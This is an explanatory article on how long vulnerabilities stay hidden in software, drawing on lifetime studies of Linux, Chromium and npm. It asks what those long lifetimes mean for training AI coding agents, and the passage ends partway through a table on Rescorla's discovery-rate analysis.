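# Latent vulnerabilities in AI-written code and the long lifetime of software bugs

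## How a software flaw is introduced, stays hidden and is found

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could exploit to do harm, for instance to read other people's data or take over a machine. Most vulnerabilities are ordinary mistakes. A programmer makes one without noticing, the program does what its users expect, and the mistake stays in the code until somebody finds it. That often takes years. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated that vulnerabilities in eleven popular open-source projects lasted around four years on average.

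Much new code now comes from coding agents, AI models that read a code base, edit files and run tools to complete a programming task. The companies behind these models replace them quickly. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI. Each company published the safety documents for its two models in July and September 2026. If a flaw takes years to be found and the model that wrote it is replaced within months, the discovery may come too late to improve that model, and it is unclear whether it would come in time to improve a successor.

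### A missing length check

Suppose a web service keeps a small record for each user who has logged in. The record has room for a display name of 64 bytes (about 64 plain letters) and, directly behind the name, a number that is zero for ordinary users and anything else for administrators. When a user changes the name, the program copies the new one into the record:

```c
struct session {
    char name[64];
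    int  is_admin;
};

memcpy(session->name, request->data, request->length);
```

The last line of the C code copies however many bytes the user sent into a 64-byte space for the name, with no earlier check to reject longer input. The developer tests the feature with a short name, an accented name and an empty one, and the page shows the right result each time. Then a stranger sends 68 bytes. The first 64 fill the space for the name, and the other four overwrite the administrator number, which is exactly four bytes long on most machines. If any of those four bytes is not zero, the stranger becomes an administrator, and the program may not crash or print an error.

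A bug is any flaw that makes a program behave differently from what its developers intended, such as a misaligned column on an invoice. The missing check is a bug too, but it is also a vulnerability because an outsider can use it to gain powers that the owners never granted. Whether a bug is a vulnerability depends largely on where the code is used. In a private script that only reads a file typed by the script's author, the same line would be little more than a bug.

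A vulnerability is latent until someone reports it, so a flaw that an attacker found last year and kept secret is still latent.

The developer in the example forgot something. People also plant flaws on purpose, in a project's code or in a model's training data, but defending against that is a separate subject. The question about training concerns unintended defects, whether a person or a model wrote them.

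### How code changes and how flaws come to light

Most software projects keep their code in a version control system such as Git, which stores the history of every file. Each recorded change, with its author and date, is called a commit. To learn how old a flaw is, researchers have to find the introducing commit, the one that first put the flaw into the code. Contributors often bundle their commits into a pull request, a proposed set of changes that project members review before accepting it.

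Review is the earliest good chance to notice the missing check, and some of it is now automatic. At Anthropic, the company's model Claude checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before those changes enter the code base. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a retrospective analysis found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website, which means it would have missed about two thirds. Anthropic describes the engineers who wrote that code as among the best in the world at building such systems.

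After a project has accepted a change, two kinds of tools can still find the flaw before an attack exposes it. Static analysis automatically inspects code for suspicious patterns without running it. A static analyser might flag the copying line above because the length comes from outside and the code never compares it with 64. Such tools also flag a lot of harmless code, and developers learn to skim the warnings. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. A fuzzer that tries names of many lengths would eventually send several thousand bytes, overrun the whole record and probably crash the program, and a developer could trace the crash back to its cause. The same fuzzer might miss the problem with the 68-byte name, because that name changes only one number and the program keeps running.

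A publicly disclosed vulnerability usually receives a numbered public entry called a CVE record. Researchers generally count vulnerabilities by these records, although one record can cover several related mistakes. A CWE class is a standard category of weakness. The missing length check belongs to the class of out-of-bounds writes. Another class is SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's text into a database command and the database executes part of that text as an instruction.

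### From introduction to installed fix

Alexopoulos and colleagues describe the life of a vulnerability through five events: its introduction, its discovery by anyone, its public disclosure, the release of a fix, and the installation of that fix on the last affected machine. Invented dates for the missing check illustrate how these events relate.

A commit introduces the flaw in March 2026. Nobody knows about it for the next four years, although anyone who found it could exploit it. In June 2030 a security researcher notices the flawed line, and a period of private knowledge begins. How dangerous this period is depends on who found the flaw and what they want. This researcher reports it privately to the project's developers. In September 2030 the developers release a corrected version and publish a CVE record on the same day, so there is no gap between disclosure and fix. If the researcher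 had posted the discovery online in June, attackers would have had a public description of the flaw for three months before a fix was available. The operators of the service then install the new version, some within hours and some many months later.

The order can vary. Vendors sometimes fix a flaw without ever disclosing it. Alexopoulos and colleagues say this happens more often with proprietary software. A study that starts from CVE records will miss these cases.

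The vulnerability lifetime is the time from the change that introduced a vulnerability to the change that fixed it, which is four and a half years in the example. This interval matters for training coding models, especially the long period before anyone finds the flaw, because until then a trainer has no sign that the code is wrong. Slow installation of the fix matters a great deal to people whose machines remain exposed, but it doesn't affect what a model could learn, because the corrected code is already public.

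A single vulnerability can be introduced or fixed by more than one commit. One CVE record from 2019 covers missing checks in several manufacturers' Bluetooth drivers in the Linux kernel, which five commits had introduced over eight years. In another Linux case, a developer introduced a memory error in 2015. About a year later, somebody removed it while cleaning up the code, without marking the change as a security fix. Six months after that, a commit for a new feature brought the error back, and a proper fix followed within a month. Alexopoulos and colleagues measure a vulnerability's lifetime in such cases from the first introducing commit to the last fixing commit, because many users run "stable" versions that receive only critical patches, and an accidental repair not labelled as a security fix would often not have reached them.

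### How much code agents write

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's code base as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leadership puts the figure above 90% when counting scripts and experimental code, The Decoder reports. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company believes this overstates the gain in productivity.

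Both firms sell coding models and could be expected to use them more than most. For programmers in general, the best recent figures come from *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Between May and July 2026, JetBrains asked over 15,000 professional developers how they had produced the previous month's code for work. On average, they attributed about 47% to agents alone, 38% to themselves with some AI assistance and 27% to themselves without any. These figures are rough because they rely on developers' memory. They also add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from ranges and JetBrains used the midpoints. Only around 22% of respondents left more than four fifths of their code to agents. However, JetBrains (2026) reported separately that 90% of professional developers in the same survey used agents at work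 at least weekly, and 68% daily.

EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that AI's share of code across the software industry as a whole remains unmeasured. In the JetBrains figures by programming language, developers who mainly write C or C++ rely on agents least and still write 38% of their code by hand. A missing length check is most dangerous in these languages because they let a program write past the end of the space it has reserved. Agents write the most in Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, at 54% to 55% of the code. Programs in these languages are largely safe from that mistake, but SQL injection and faulty permission checks are as possible there as anywhere.

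### What a coding model learns from

AI developers train a coding model in two broad stages. In the first, they collect an enormous body of text, including much public source code, and train the model to predict each next fragment from what comes before. The model learns the grammar of programming languages, the common libraries and the habits of the people who wrote the code. The training text also includes those people's mistakes. Latent vulnerabilities aren't labelled, so a line that copies data without checking its length looks like any other line published by a competent programmer.

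The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person or another model that reads the code, but very often it is a set of automatic tests, because tests take few resources to run and give the same result every time. SWE-bench, a standard measure of programming ability, illustrates the format. According to Anthropic, it gives a model a real code base and a real bug report, and the model has to write a change that fixes the problem and passes the project's own tests. Within two years, models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly the maximum.

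Code that passes such tests works on the inputs somebody thought to try, but an attacker may still be able to abuse it. Sun and colleagues measure function and security separately. A solution's *pass* score is 1 if the code does what the task describes and 0 if it does not. Its *sec* score is 1 if a prepared attack on the finished program fails and 0 if it succeeds. They count a solution as good only if *pass* × *sec* = 1, with a separate *sec* for each class of weakness that the task makes plausible. The version of the display-name feature with the length check scores 1 on both, while the version without it scores *pass* = 1 and *sec* = 0.

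Suppose the training reward is *pass* alone, so both versions earn 1. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each attempt's score with the average for the same task and shift the model towards attempts that score above it. Because the two versions score the same, these methods don't favour one over the other, however often the exercise is repeated. Whether the model tends to write the check then depends on what it learned in the first stage and from other tasks. If the version without the check is shorter and the grader also rewards brevity, training could favour that version.

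A trainer can add attacks to the grading, and researchers have begun to do so. An attack that sends 68 bytes would immediately distinguish the two versions, but it would find only the flaw it was written for. Sun and colleagues write that such tests give an upper bound on a program's security, because a successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, while a failed one does not rule out that a different input would have worked.

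Models already in use also provide signals. In Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026), Pichai said that the company's internal developer tools process more than three trillion tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) each day, and that this scale "creates a powerful feedback loop to improve our current and future models". He did not say which signals Google feeds back. In any such system, the earliest signals are whether the code ran, whether the tests passed and whether the engineer kept the change. The display-name feature would do well on all three in March 2026, more than four years before the researcher's letter would reach the project in June 2030.

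## How long vulnerabilities stay in code

The display-name example assumes a wait of more than four years, and real vulnerabilities often last about as long. To measure a vulnerability's lifetime, researchers need the dates of the commit that introduced it and the commit that fixed it. The fix is usually easier to date, because developers often name the CVE record in the fixing commit, or the record links to that commit. Nobody marks the introducing commit, since its author doesn't know that anything is wrong. Researchers have to work out its date from the code's history, and their results depend on their method and on which flaws they count.

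### Tracing a fix back to its origin

The command `git blame` lists the commit that last changed each line of a file. In blame tracing, researchers run it on the lines that a fix touches and treat the commits it returns as possible sources of the bug. The method identifies the wrong commit when somebody has since edited the flawed line for an unrelated reason. If a line has contained a mistake since 2026 and a developer renames a variable on it in 2028, Git returns the 2028 commit.

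*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) applied blame tracing to 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. For each vulnerability, it found when each line that the fix deleted or changed had last been edited, and used the most recent date. A flaw is rarely newer than the last edit to the flawed lines, so the time from that date to the fix is a lower bound on the flaw's lifetime. By this measure, half of the projects had a median lifetime above 438 days, and a third of all the vulnerabilities had lasted more than three years. The oldest, in the Kerberos login software, had lasted over 21 years.

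The estimated lifetime was under ten days for 6.5% of the vulnerabilities. Li and Paxson inspected these cases and found that the flaws were older, but somebody had recently edited the same code. Fixes that only add lines are a bigger obstacle. The simplest repair for the display-name feature is to insert a length check above the copying line. This deletes nothing, so there is no old line to trace. Li and Paxson skipped such fixes, which made up 22.8% of the total.

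Alexopoulos and colleagues trace these fixes too. Where a fix adds a block of two or more lines, they look up the existing lines directly before and after it. They also don't pick one suspect. They average the dates of all the suspects and give each commit a weight equal to the number of times `git blame` returned it:

```
estimated date = d_ref + [b1 × (d1 − d_ref) + ... + bn × (dn − d_ref)] / (b1 + ... + bn)
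```

Here d1 is the date of one suspect commit, b1 is the number of times Git returned it, and so on for all n suspects. The reference date d_ref turns calendar dates into numbers of days. Alexopoulos and colleagues use 1 January 1900, but any other date gives the same result.

Suppose the developers of the invented service repair the missing check in September 2030 by rewriting six lines. Three of the old lines still date from the original feature in March 2026. Somebody renamed a variable on two others in 2028, and somebody reworded an error message on the last one in 2029. With 1 January 2026 as day 0, the calculation looks like this:

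| Commit | Date | Day | Lines | Lines × day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feature | 2 March 2026 | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Renamed variable | 20 February 2028 | 780 | 2 | 1,560 |
| Reworded message | 14 June 2029 | 1,260 | 1 | 1,260 |
| Total | | | 6 | 3,000 |

The estimated introduction date is 3,000 / 6, or day 500, in May 2027. If the fix arrives on day 1,710, the estimated lifetime is 1,210 days. The true lifetime is 1,650 days, so the estimate is 440 days too short. Li and Paxson's rule would give only 450 days, because it counts from the reworded message.

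Alexopoulos and colleagues measured such errors on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose introducing commits were already known. Most came from the Linux kernel, where Ubuntu's security team had identified them, and the rest from the Chromium browser and the Apache web server. These vulnerabilities had lasted 1,248 days on average. Li and Paxson's rule underestimated this average by 347 days, and the weighted average overestimated it by 117 days.

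Errors for single vulnerabilities were much larger, with a standard deviation of 933 days, or about two and a half years. Because the errors go in both directions, they mostly cancel out in a large group. Alexopoulos and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about 395 days for an average over 20 vulnerabilities and about 176 days for an average over 100. They therefore report no average for fewer than 20. The method can show how long flaws in Chromium typically last, but it can't reliably show who introduced a particular flaw, so a trainer who wants to know which model wrote a flaw needs the commit that introduced it.

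Attempts to identify the single commit that introduced a vulnerability have had mixed results. VCCFinder's developers, whose tool flags risky commits, choose the commit that `git blame` returns most often. They checked 96 results by hand and put the accuracy at 96%. Alexopoulos and colleagues got only about 40% when they tried the same rule on vulnerabilities with known origins. In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues checked 376 results of a similar method and judged 68% correct. They also found that, on average, at least four commits contribute to a vulnerability, so there may be no single commit to identify.

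The largest test uses Linux, whose developers often add a "Fixes:" line to a bug fix's commit description to name the commit that caused the bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared six versions of blame tracing with 76,046 of these developer judgements. For each version, between 40% and 60% of the commits it returned were correct, and it found between 40% and 60% of the correct commits. More than 17% of the fixes deleted no lines, so these versions had nothing to trace. In over 13% of cases, the fix and the commit that caused the bug had no file in common. In one such case, a developer changed a constant that several files used and forgot to add a unit conversion in one of them. The fix corrected that file, which the original commit had not changed.

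### Eleven projects compared

Alexopoulos and colleagues then studied eleven projects written mainly in C or C++. They linked 5,914 CVE records, about half of the projects' total, to a fix and obtained lifetimes for 5,436 of them. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days and the median was 1,078, with a minority of very old flaws raising the mean.

| Project | Mean lifetime (days) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|
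| Chromium (browser) | 758 | 585 |
| FFmpeg (audio and video tools) | 1,092 | 846 |
| Firefox (browser) | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux (operating system kernel) | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| tcpdump (network analysis tool) | 3,169 | 3,236 |
| All eleven projects | 1,501 | 1,078 |

The Linux figure of about 4.7 years agrees well with earlier work that didn't rely on automatic tracing. In 2010, the journalist Jonathan Corbet found that security flaws in Linux lasted roughly five years, according to Kees Cook's *Security bug lifetime* (2016).

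Vulnerability lifetimes closely follow the age of the code. A project that constantly rewrites its code has few old lines in which an old flaw could survive, whether or not anyone is looking for flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore advise against ranking projects by lifetime alone. For example, Chromium's shorter lifetimes don't necessarily mean that its developers find flaws four times as fast as tcpdump's.

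The average lifetime of the flaws fixed in a given year also rose, by about 43 days per year across all the projects. The increase was clear in Chromium, Linux and the Apache web server, but Firefox showed none. Alexopoulos and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that developers add new flaws at least about as fast as they fix old ones, while the code as a whole ages. A more optimistic explanation is that developers are clearing a backlog. In 2010, a Linux developer told Corbet that new static analysis tools were mostly finding ancient flaws, and that the project was fixing security problems faster than it created them. If this fully explained the increase, young flaws should become rarer and the distribution of lifetimes should change shape, but Alexopoulos and colleagues found that it kept the same shape and stretched. They also found that fixed flaws were younger on average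 than the surrounding code, and that in Chromium this gap was growing, which may mean that some of the oldest code has become fairly safe.

When Alexopoulos and colleagues looked at Linux, Chromium and Firefox separately, they found no statistically significant difference in how long different types of flaw lasted. The averages did differ in the combined data, where faulty input checks lasted 1,354 days and violations of ordinary coding practice, such as endless loops and divisions by zero, lasted 1,761. In Firefox, however, the coding-practice flaws had the shortest average, at 715 days. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each group. A type of flaw that is especially common in projects where flaws last a long time will have a high overall average, even if it lasts no longer than other flaws in the same project.

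Li and Paxson found large differences between types of vulnerability, with a median lifetime of 230 days for SQL injection and 781 days for buffer overflows, which include the missing length check. They report that giving each project equal weight did not change this. SQL injection mostly affects web applications, while buffer overflows mostly affect C and C++ programs, and Li and Paxson suspect that the kind of software accounts for part of the difference.

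### The share fixed within a given time

The lifetimes in the combined data closely follow an exponential distribution. This pattern arises when the discovery rate, the chance per unit of time that someone finds a still-hidden flaw, does not change with the flaw's age. A lifetime also includes the time between discovery and fix, but that delay is usually short compared with the years before discovery.

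Let m be the mean lifetime in days. With a constant rate, each remaining flaw has a chance of 1/m of reaching its end on any given day. After one day, a share of 1 − 1/m is left. After two days it is (1 − 1/m)², and after t days it is (1 − 1/m) to the power t. When m is large, this is almost exactly exp(−t/m), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, to the power x. The rest of the flaws are gone:

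```
share fixed within t days = 1 − exp(−t/m)
```

With the overall mean lifetime of 1,501 days, t/m for one year is 365/1,501, or about 0.243. The share of flaws remaining is exp(−0.243), or about 0.78, so developers fix about 22% within a year. The table gives the same calculation for other periods, and includes Chromium, where lifetimes are short, and OpenSSL, where they are long.

| Time since introduction | Chromium (m = 758) | All projects (m = 1,501) | OpenSSL (m = 2,602) |
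|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| 6 months | 21% | 11% | 7% |
| 1 year | 38% | 22% | 13% |
| 2 years | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| 5 years | 91% | 70% | 50% |

The formula matches the combined data well. Developers had fixed 10% of the flaws after 188 days, 50% after 1,081 days and 90% after 3,520 days, and the formula gives 11.7%, 51.3% and 90.4% for those times. It fits OpenSSL less well. An exponential distribution with OpenSSL's mean would have a median of about 1,800 days, but the actual median is 2,509, so the early percentages in the last column are probably too high. The 90-day row is the least certain in every column, because the individual lifetimes come mostly from blame tracing and can easily be wrong by a year or more.

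If the discovery rate is constant, a flaw that has survived for five years is as likely to be fixed in its sixth year as a new flaw is in its first.

These percentages cover only flaws that somebody eventually found, fixed and recorded. Nobody knows what fraction of all flaws that is, but if people ever find only two thirds of them, the share fixed within the first year falls from 22% to about 14%. A flaw that a colleague notices within days rarely gets a CVE record, which biases that share downward. Alexopoulos and colleagues mention that many Linux bugs found by fuzzing have no CVE record, in some cases because developers fixed them before the next release.

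### Why Linux bugs in general are younger

A study of Linux bugs of every kind found a much shorter lifetime. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) collected 125,183 bugs using "Fixes:" tags instead of blame tracing. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years. Developers fixed 57% of them within a year, but 13.5% lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten.

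One reason for the gap is that most of these bugs are not known vulnerabilities. Only 158 of Qu's entries have a CVE number. People complain when an ordinary bug crashes the machine or stops a device from working, but the missing length check causes no trouble for anyone who types a normal name.

Another reason is that Qu's data include many bugs that developers caught before users received the code. LWN, a Linux news site, counted 2,784 commits with "Fixes:" tags in version 6.0 of the kernel. Of these, 672 fixed bugs introduced during work on that same version, so no released kernel contained them. Shape of Code's *lifetime of coding mistakes in the linux kernel* (2025) examined 53 releases and found that most of the fixes made before a release came in the first few days of work on it. In a follow-up article, Qu (2026) also reports that bugs lasted 0.88 years on average when the person who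 introduced them fixed them, and 2.59 years when someone else did.

Newer CVE data suggest that these early catches matter a lot. Since February 2024, the Linux project has assigned its own CVE numbers, and it gives one to almost any fix for a weakness in a stable release, including many flaws that would not have counted as vulnerabilities before. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) still found a median of 5.4 years (1,976 days) from introduction to fix across 6,464 of the new records. More than 89% of the fixes came over a year after the flaw was introduced. So a stricter definition of a vulnerability can't be the main reason CVE lifetimes are longer than those of Qu's bugs.

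The 5.4 years are not directly comparable with the other Linux figures. Linux maintains several old versions of the kernel in separate long-term branches, and Przymus and colleagues count a vulnerability once for each affected release, with the lifetime running until the fix reaches that branch. The median lifetime was 1,112 days in the newest branch they studied and 2,677 in the oldest. Part of this difference arises because an old branch mostly contains old code, so a flaw fixed there today has usually been around for years. Flaws that developers caught early never reached a long-term branch and don't appear in the data.

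Qu found differences between types of bug. Race conditions, in which the result depends on the exact timing of two activities, lasted 5.1 years on average, while errors in which the program follows an empty memory reference lasted 2.2 years. Timing-related flaws also had the longest average lifetime, 1,905 days, in the Linux data of Alexopoulos and colleagues, although their findings seem to contradict Qu's. They had fewer than 1,500 Linux vulnerabilities spread over six categories, so the difference could have been chance. Qu had far more cases, but sorted them using keywords in the commit descriptions. Timing bugs in Linux probably stay hidden longer, but it is unclear whether this holds for other projects.

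### The flaws that nobody has found yet

Qu also grouped the bugs by the year in which they entered the code, and the results look like rapid progress:

| Year introduced | Found within 1 year | Average lifetime (years) | Number of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0% | 9.9 | 1,033 |
| 2014 | 31% | 3.9 | 3,991 |
| 2018 | 54% | 1.7 | 11,334 |
| 2022 | 69% | 0.8 | 11,090 |

Qu collected the data in January 2026, so bugs not found by then have no recorded lifetime and are missing from the table. For example, the table can't include a bug from 2022 that will take ten years to find. Statisticians call this problem right-censoring.

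The average lifetime of known flaws can fall by more than half even when flaws are not being found any faster, because people have had less time to find the newer ones. Suppose that flaws introduced in mid-2010 and mid-2022 have the same exponential distribution of lifetimes, with an average of four years. By January 2026, people have had fifteen and a half years to find the older flaws, and those found so far lasted 3.7 years on average. They have had only three and a half years to find the newer flaws, and those found so far lasted 1.5 years on average.

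Qu points out the right-censoring and suggests that the share found within one year is a fairer comparison. It is, but it has a milder form of the same problem because the percentages include only bugs already found. In the imaginary example, 23% of the known flaws from 2010 were found within a year, compared with 38% of those from 2022. The 2022 share is higher because the flaws that take longer to find are still hidden and so are missing from the total.

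The history of the "Fixes:" tag distorts the table further. According to LWN, the first commit to use the tag in its current form was made in October 2013. LWN's *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release* lists no tagged fixes for the versions released in 2010. If a developer introduced a bug in 2010 and a colleague fixed it six months later, the fix would almost certainly have no tag, and Qu's search would miss it. Only bugs that survived until developers began to use the tag could enter the data. The 0% for 2010 therefore does not show how quickly people found bugs at the time, and the average of 9.9 years is far too high.

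The tag caught on slowly, so the same problem affects the 2014 figures to a lesser degree. Lyu and colleagues count fewer than 200 tagged fixes in 2013 and a steady 11,000 to 13,000 a year since 2019. The share of commits with a tag had risen to almost 12.5% by kernel version 4.20, according to Smackerel of Opinion (2019). The problem also affects comparisons between parts of the kernel. A reader quoted in LWN's *Comments on "Development statistics for 6.17"* (2025) recalls that the networking developers began to insist on the tag before others did.

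The rise from 54% for 2018 to 69% for 2022 is the most believable part of the trend, because the tag was already common by then. Qu attributes the rise to more reviewers and to better fuzzing and other testing tools. Some of it must come from right-censoring, but the table alone can't show how much.

Right-censoring will affect any study of AI-written code for years. Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025. A flaw it added that month can have a recorded lifetime of at most 22 months today. Even if the lifetimes of such flaws were exponentially distributed with a mean of four years, those found so far would have lasted only about ten months on average.

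### JavaScript and other languages

Alexopoulos and colleagues studied C and C++, but developers delegate the largest share of their code to agents when working in Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Researchers have found that vulnerabilities last for years in other languages too. Iannone and colleagues studied 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 projects in various languages and found that half had lasted at least 511 days.

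The best recent figures for JavaScript come from *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026), which studied about 1,500 vulnerabilities in npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages (ready-made code that programmers build into their own software). The median time between the first affected release of a package and the release that fixed the flaw was 59 months. The median time until a public vulnerability database listed the flaw was 71 months. In 83% of cases, the fix came out before the public entry.

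Robinson and colleagues use the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to deal with right-censoring. At each age when developers fix vulnerabilities, the method calculates the share of those still under observation that remain unfixed, then multiplies these shares together. Suppose a study follows ten vulnerabilities. Developers fix two at the age of one year, so 80% survive. Three newer ones are still unfixed when the study ends, before they reach the age of two years, so they drop out. Developers fix one of the remaining five at the age of two years, so the estimated share that survives is 80% of 80%, or 64%. The three that dropped out still count in the first 80%, because researchers observed them at the age of one year.

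This method only works for reported vulnerabilities. It accounts for those that had no fix yet, about 7% in the npm study, but it can't account for latent ones because nobody knows how many there are or when they entered the code.

*Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025) compared package collections for eight programming ecosystems. The average lifetime of a vulnerability ranged from 847 days for Rust to 1,473 days for Ruby. Across all eight, it rose from 1,056 days in 2017 to 1,956 in 2024. The collections also aged over that period, leaving room for older flaws, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that security became much worse. Like Robinson and colleagues, Akhavani and colleagues measure from release to release and rely on the list of affected versions in each vulnerability report. If a report lists every version before the fix, the flaw will look as old as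 the package.

Some published lifetimes leave out the time before a vulnerability is publicly known. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a median "CVE lifetime" of 34 days. The count starts when a CVE number first appears in public, either in a commit or in the official record, so the figure measures how quickly developers respond to a known vulnerability.

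## Why some flaws stay hidden, and whether the supply runs out

Most of a vulnerability's lifetime passes before anyone notices it. How long that takes depends on how noticeable the flaw is and how hard people look. One Linux bug that lasted from 2006 to 2025 had almost no noticeable signs.

### A nineteen-year leak in netfilter

Netfilter, the part of the Linux kernel that filters network traffic, keeps a table with an entry for every current connection. Several parts of the kernel may need the same entry at once, so each entry has a reference count, the number of users it has. Code raises the count by one when it starts using an entry and lowers it by one when it finishes. The kernel frees the entry's memory only when the count reaches zero.

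The function that lists this table could deadlock, meaning that two activities would wait for each other forever. In August 2006, the developer Patrick McHardy fixed it by removing a line that lowered a reference count. According to Qu, this ended the deadlock but introduced a leak.

The function sends the list in pieces. When a piece is full, it saves its place in the table and stops. In simplified form, with the missing check included, the code for stopping looks like this:

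```c
if (no_room_left) {
    if (entry != saved)      /* the missing check */
        entry->count++;
    saved = entry;
    break;
}
```

Suppose that an entry has a count of 1 because its connection is active. Without the check, the following can happen:

1. The listing runs out of room at this entry. The function saves the entry and raises its count to 2, so that the kernel won't free it in the meantime.
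2. The listing resumes and stops at the same entry again. The function saves it a second time and raises the count to 3.
3. The function releases the saved entry, but only once. The count falls to 2.
4. The connection ends and the count falls to 1. It never reaches 0, so the kernel never frees the entry.

With the check, the count would stay at 2 in the second step and end at 0.

A leaked entry takes up very little memory, and the machine keeps working. But when somebody shuts down a container, an isolated environment with its own network, the kernel waits for the container's entries to disappear before it removes the network. A leaked entry never disappears, so the kernel waits forever. Qu doesn't describe an attack that uses the leak, and the leak may be only a bug, not a vulnerability.

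A listing rarely stops twice at the same entry. Florian Westphal, who fixed the bug in August 2025, reproduced it in about 20 minutes by running a kernel test that resizes the table in a loop. If the waiting time is random with an average of 20 minutes, a one-minute test has about a 5% chance (1 − exp(−1/20)) of causing the leak. Even then, the list would look correct, so to find the leak the tester would have to shut down the container and work out why it hung.

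The mistake was easier to see in the commit than in the running program. Qu trained a model called VulnBERT to recognise commits that introduce bugs, and it rated the 2006 commit 72% likely to have introduced one. One clue was that the changed code still raised a reference count but no longer lowered it. Nobody had such a tool in 2006, and Qu warns that a model trained on known bugs may miss new kinds.

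### Other ways to escape notice

Bugs that depend on timing can be even harder to trigger. Qu suggests that some occur once in a million executions, and tools that monitor a running program for timing errors can report only those that occur during monitoring. Fuzzing has a similar limit. Syzkaller, a fuzzer for the Linux kernel, works well for testing single requests to the kernel but poorly for finding bugs that need a long, valid sequence of network packets.

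In Linux, bugs lasted an average of 4.2 years in the drivers for CAN bus, a network used in vehicles, and 1.4 years in the graphics code. Qu thinks this is because few people test the CAN bus drivers, while the graphics code has its own fuzzing systems. That is plausible, but the graphics code may also be younger, and bug lifetimes closely follow the age of the code.

Some flaws have no effect with sensible input. Qu often found errors in size calculations among the bugs that had survived for more than ten years. Suppose a program reserves 16 bytes for each item in a list and stores the total in a 32-bit number, which can't exceed 4,294,967,295. An honest user is unlikely to send a list of 268,435,457 items, which needs 4,294,967,312 bytes. If someone does, the total wraps around to 16, so the program reserves room for one item and then writes far past the end.

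Developers have little reason to reread old code that works, and rereading doesn't always reveal its flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla mentions vulnerabilities in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. They came from the original SSH code, and the OpenSSH team's audits had missed them.

A fix can also leave part of a vulnerability in place. In January 2020, a developer added a netfilter feature that let users specify the lengths of several fields. Four years later, another developer noticed that the code never checked whether these lengths added up correctly. He added a check, although he had not managed to crash the kernel. In January 2025, a security researcher found a way around the check, and a second fix followed. About 7% of the 4,080 security fixes that Li and Paxson studied did not fully remove the vulnerability, according to *SoK* (Lbath,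 Suri and colleagues, 2026).

Sometimes people see a flaw without recognising how serious it is. In *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) looked for early traces of vulnerabilities on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of the 20,951 CVE records with such traces, 3,228 had a first trace at least a year older than the public record. The researchers examined 94 of these by hand and found that the main causes of delay were late reporting to the public database, misjudged severity and unmaintained projects. The median time to a fix was 9 days, but the median time to public disclosure was 619 days. In such cases, a trainer who reads a project's discussions and commits could learn about a flaw long before one who waits for the CVE record.

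### Does searching use up the supply?

Somebody eventually found all of these flaws. Lifetime studies can't include the ones that are still hidden, but researchers can look for signs that the supply is running out. Suppose a released version of a program contains a fixed number of flaws and the repairs add no new ones. Each discovery leaves fewer flaws to find, so discoveries should become rarer. The Goel–Okumoto model, a standard model of software reliability, describes this with the same exponential curve as the lifetimes:

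```
expected discoveries per year = N × b × exp(−b × t)
```

Here N is the number of flaws at release, b is the yearly discovery rate for each flaw, and t is the number of years since release. Two invented programs illustrate why the size of the supply matters:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws at release (N) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Discovery rate per flaw (b) | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Found in the first year | 18.1 | 20.0 |
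| Found in the eighth year | 4.5 | 19.7 |
| Chance of finding a given flaw within a year | 18% | 0.2% |

After one year, the two programs look almost the same. By year eight, people have found most of the flaws in program A, but program B is still about as dangerous as it was.

Rescorla wanted to know which program real software resembles, because this affects whether flaws are worth finding and publishing. Publication helps attackers break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. Rescorla reasoned that it reduces the damage only if p × (C_priv + C_pub) is greater than C_pub, where C_pub is the damage from these attacks, C_priv is the extra damage if attackers find the flaw first and use it in secret, and p is the chance that they would find it. If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p must be above 80%. In program B, p would be far lower for many years.

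For the 2004 workshop paper, Rescorla used a May 2003 copy of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. He first counted how many flaws people reported in each quarter after the release of four operating systems, and fitted a straight line to the counts:

| System | Released | Flaws | Change in quarterly reports, per quarter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
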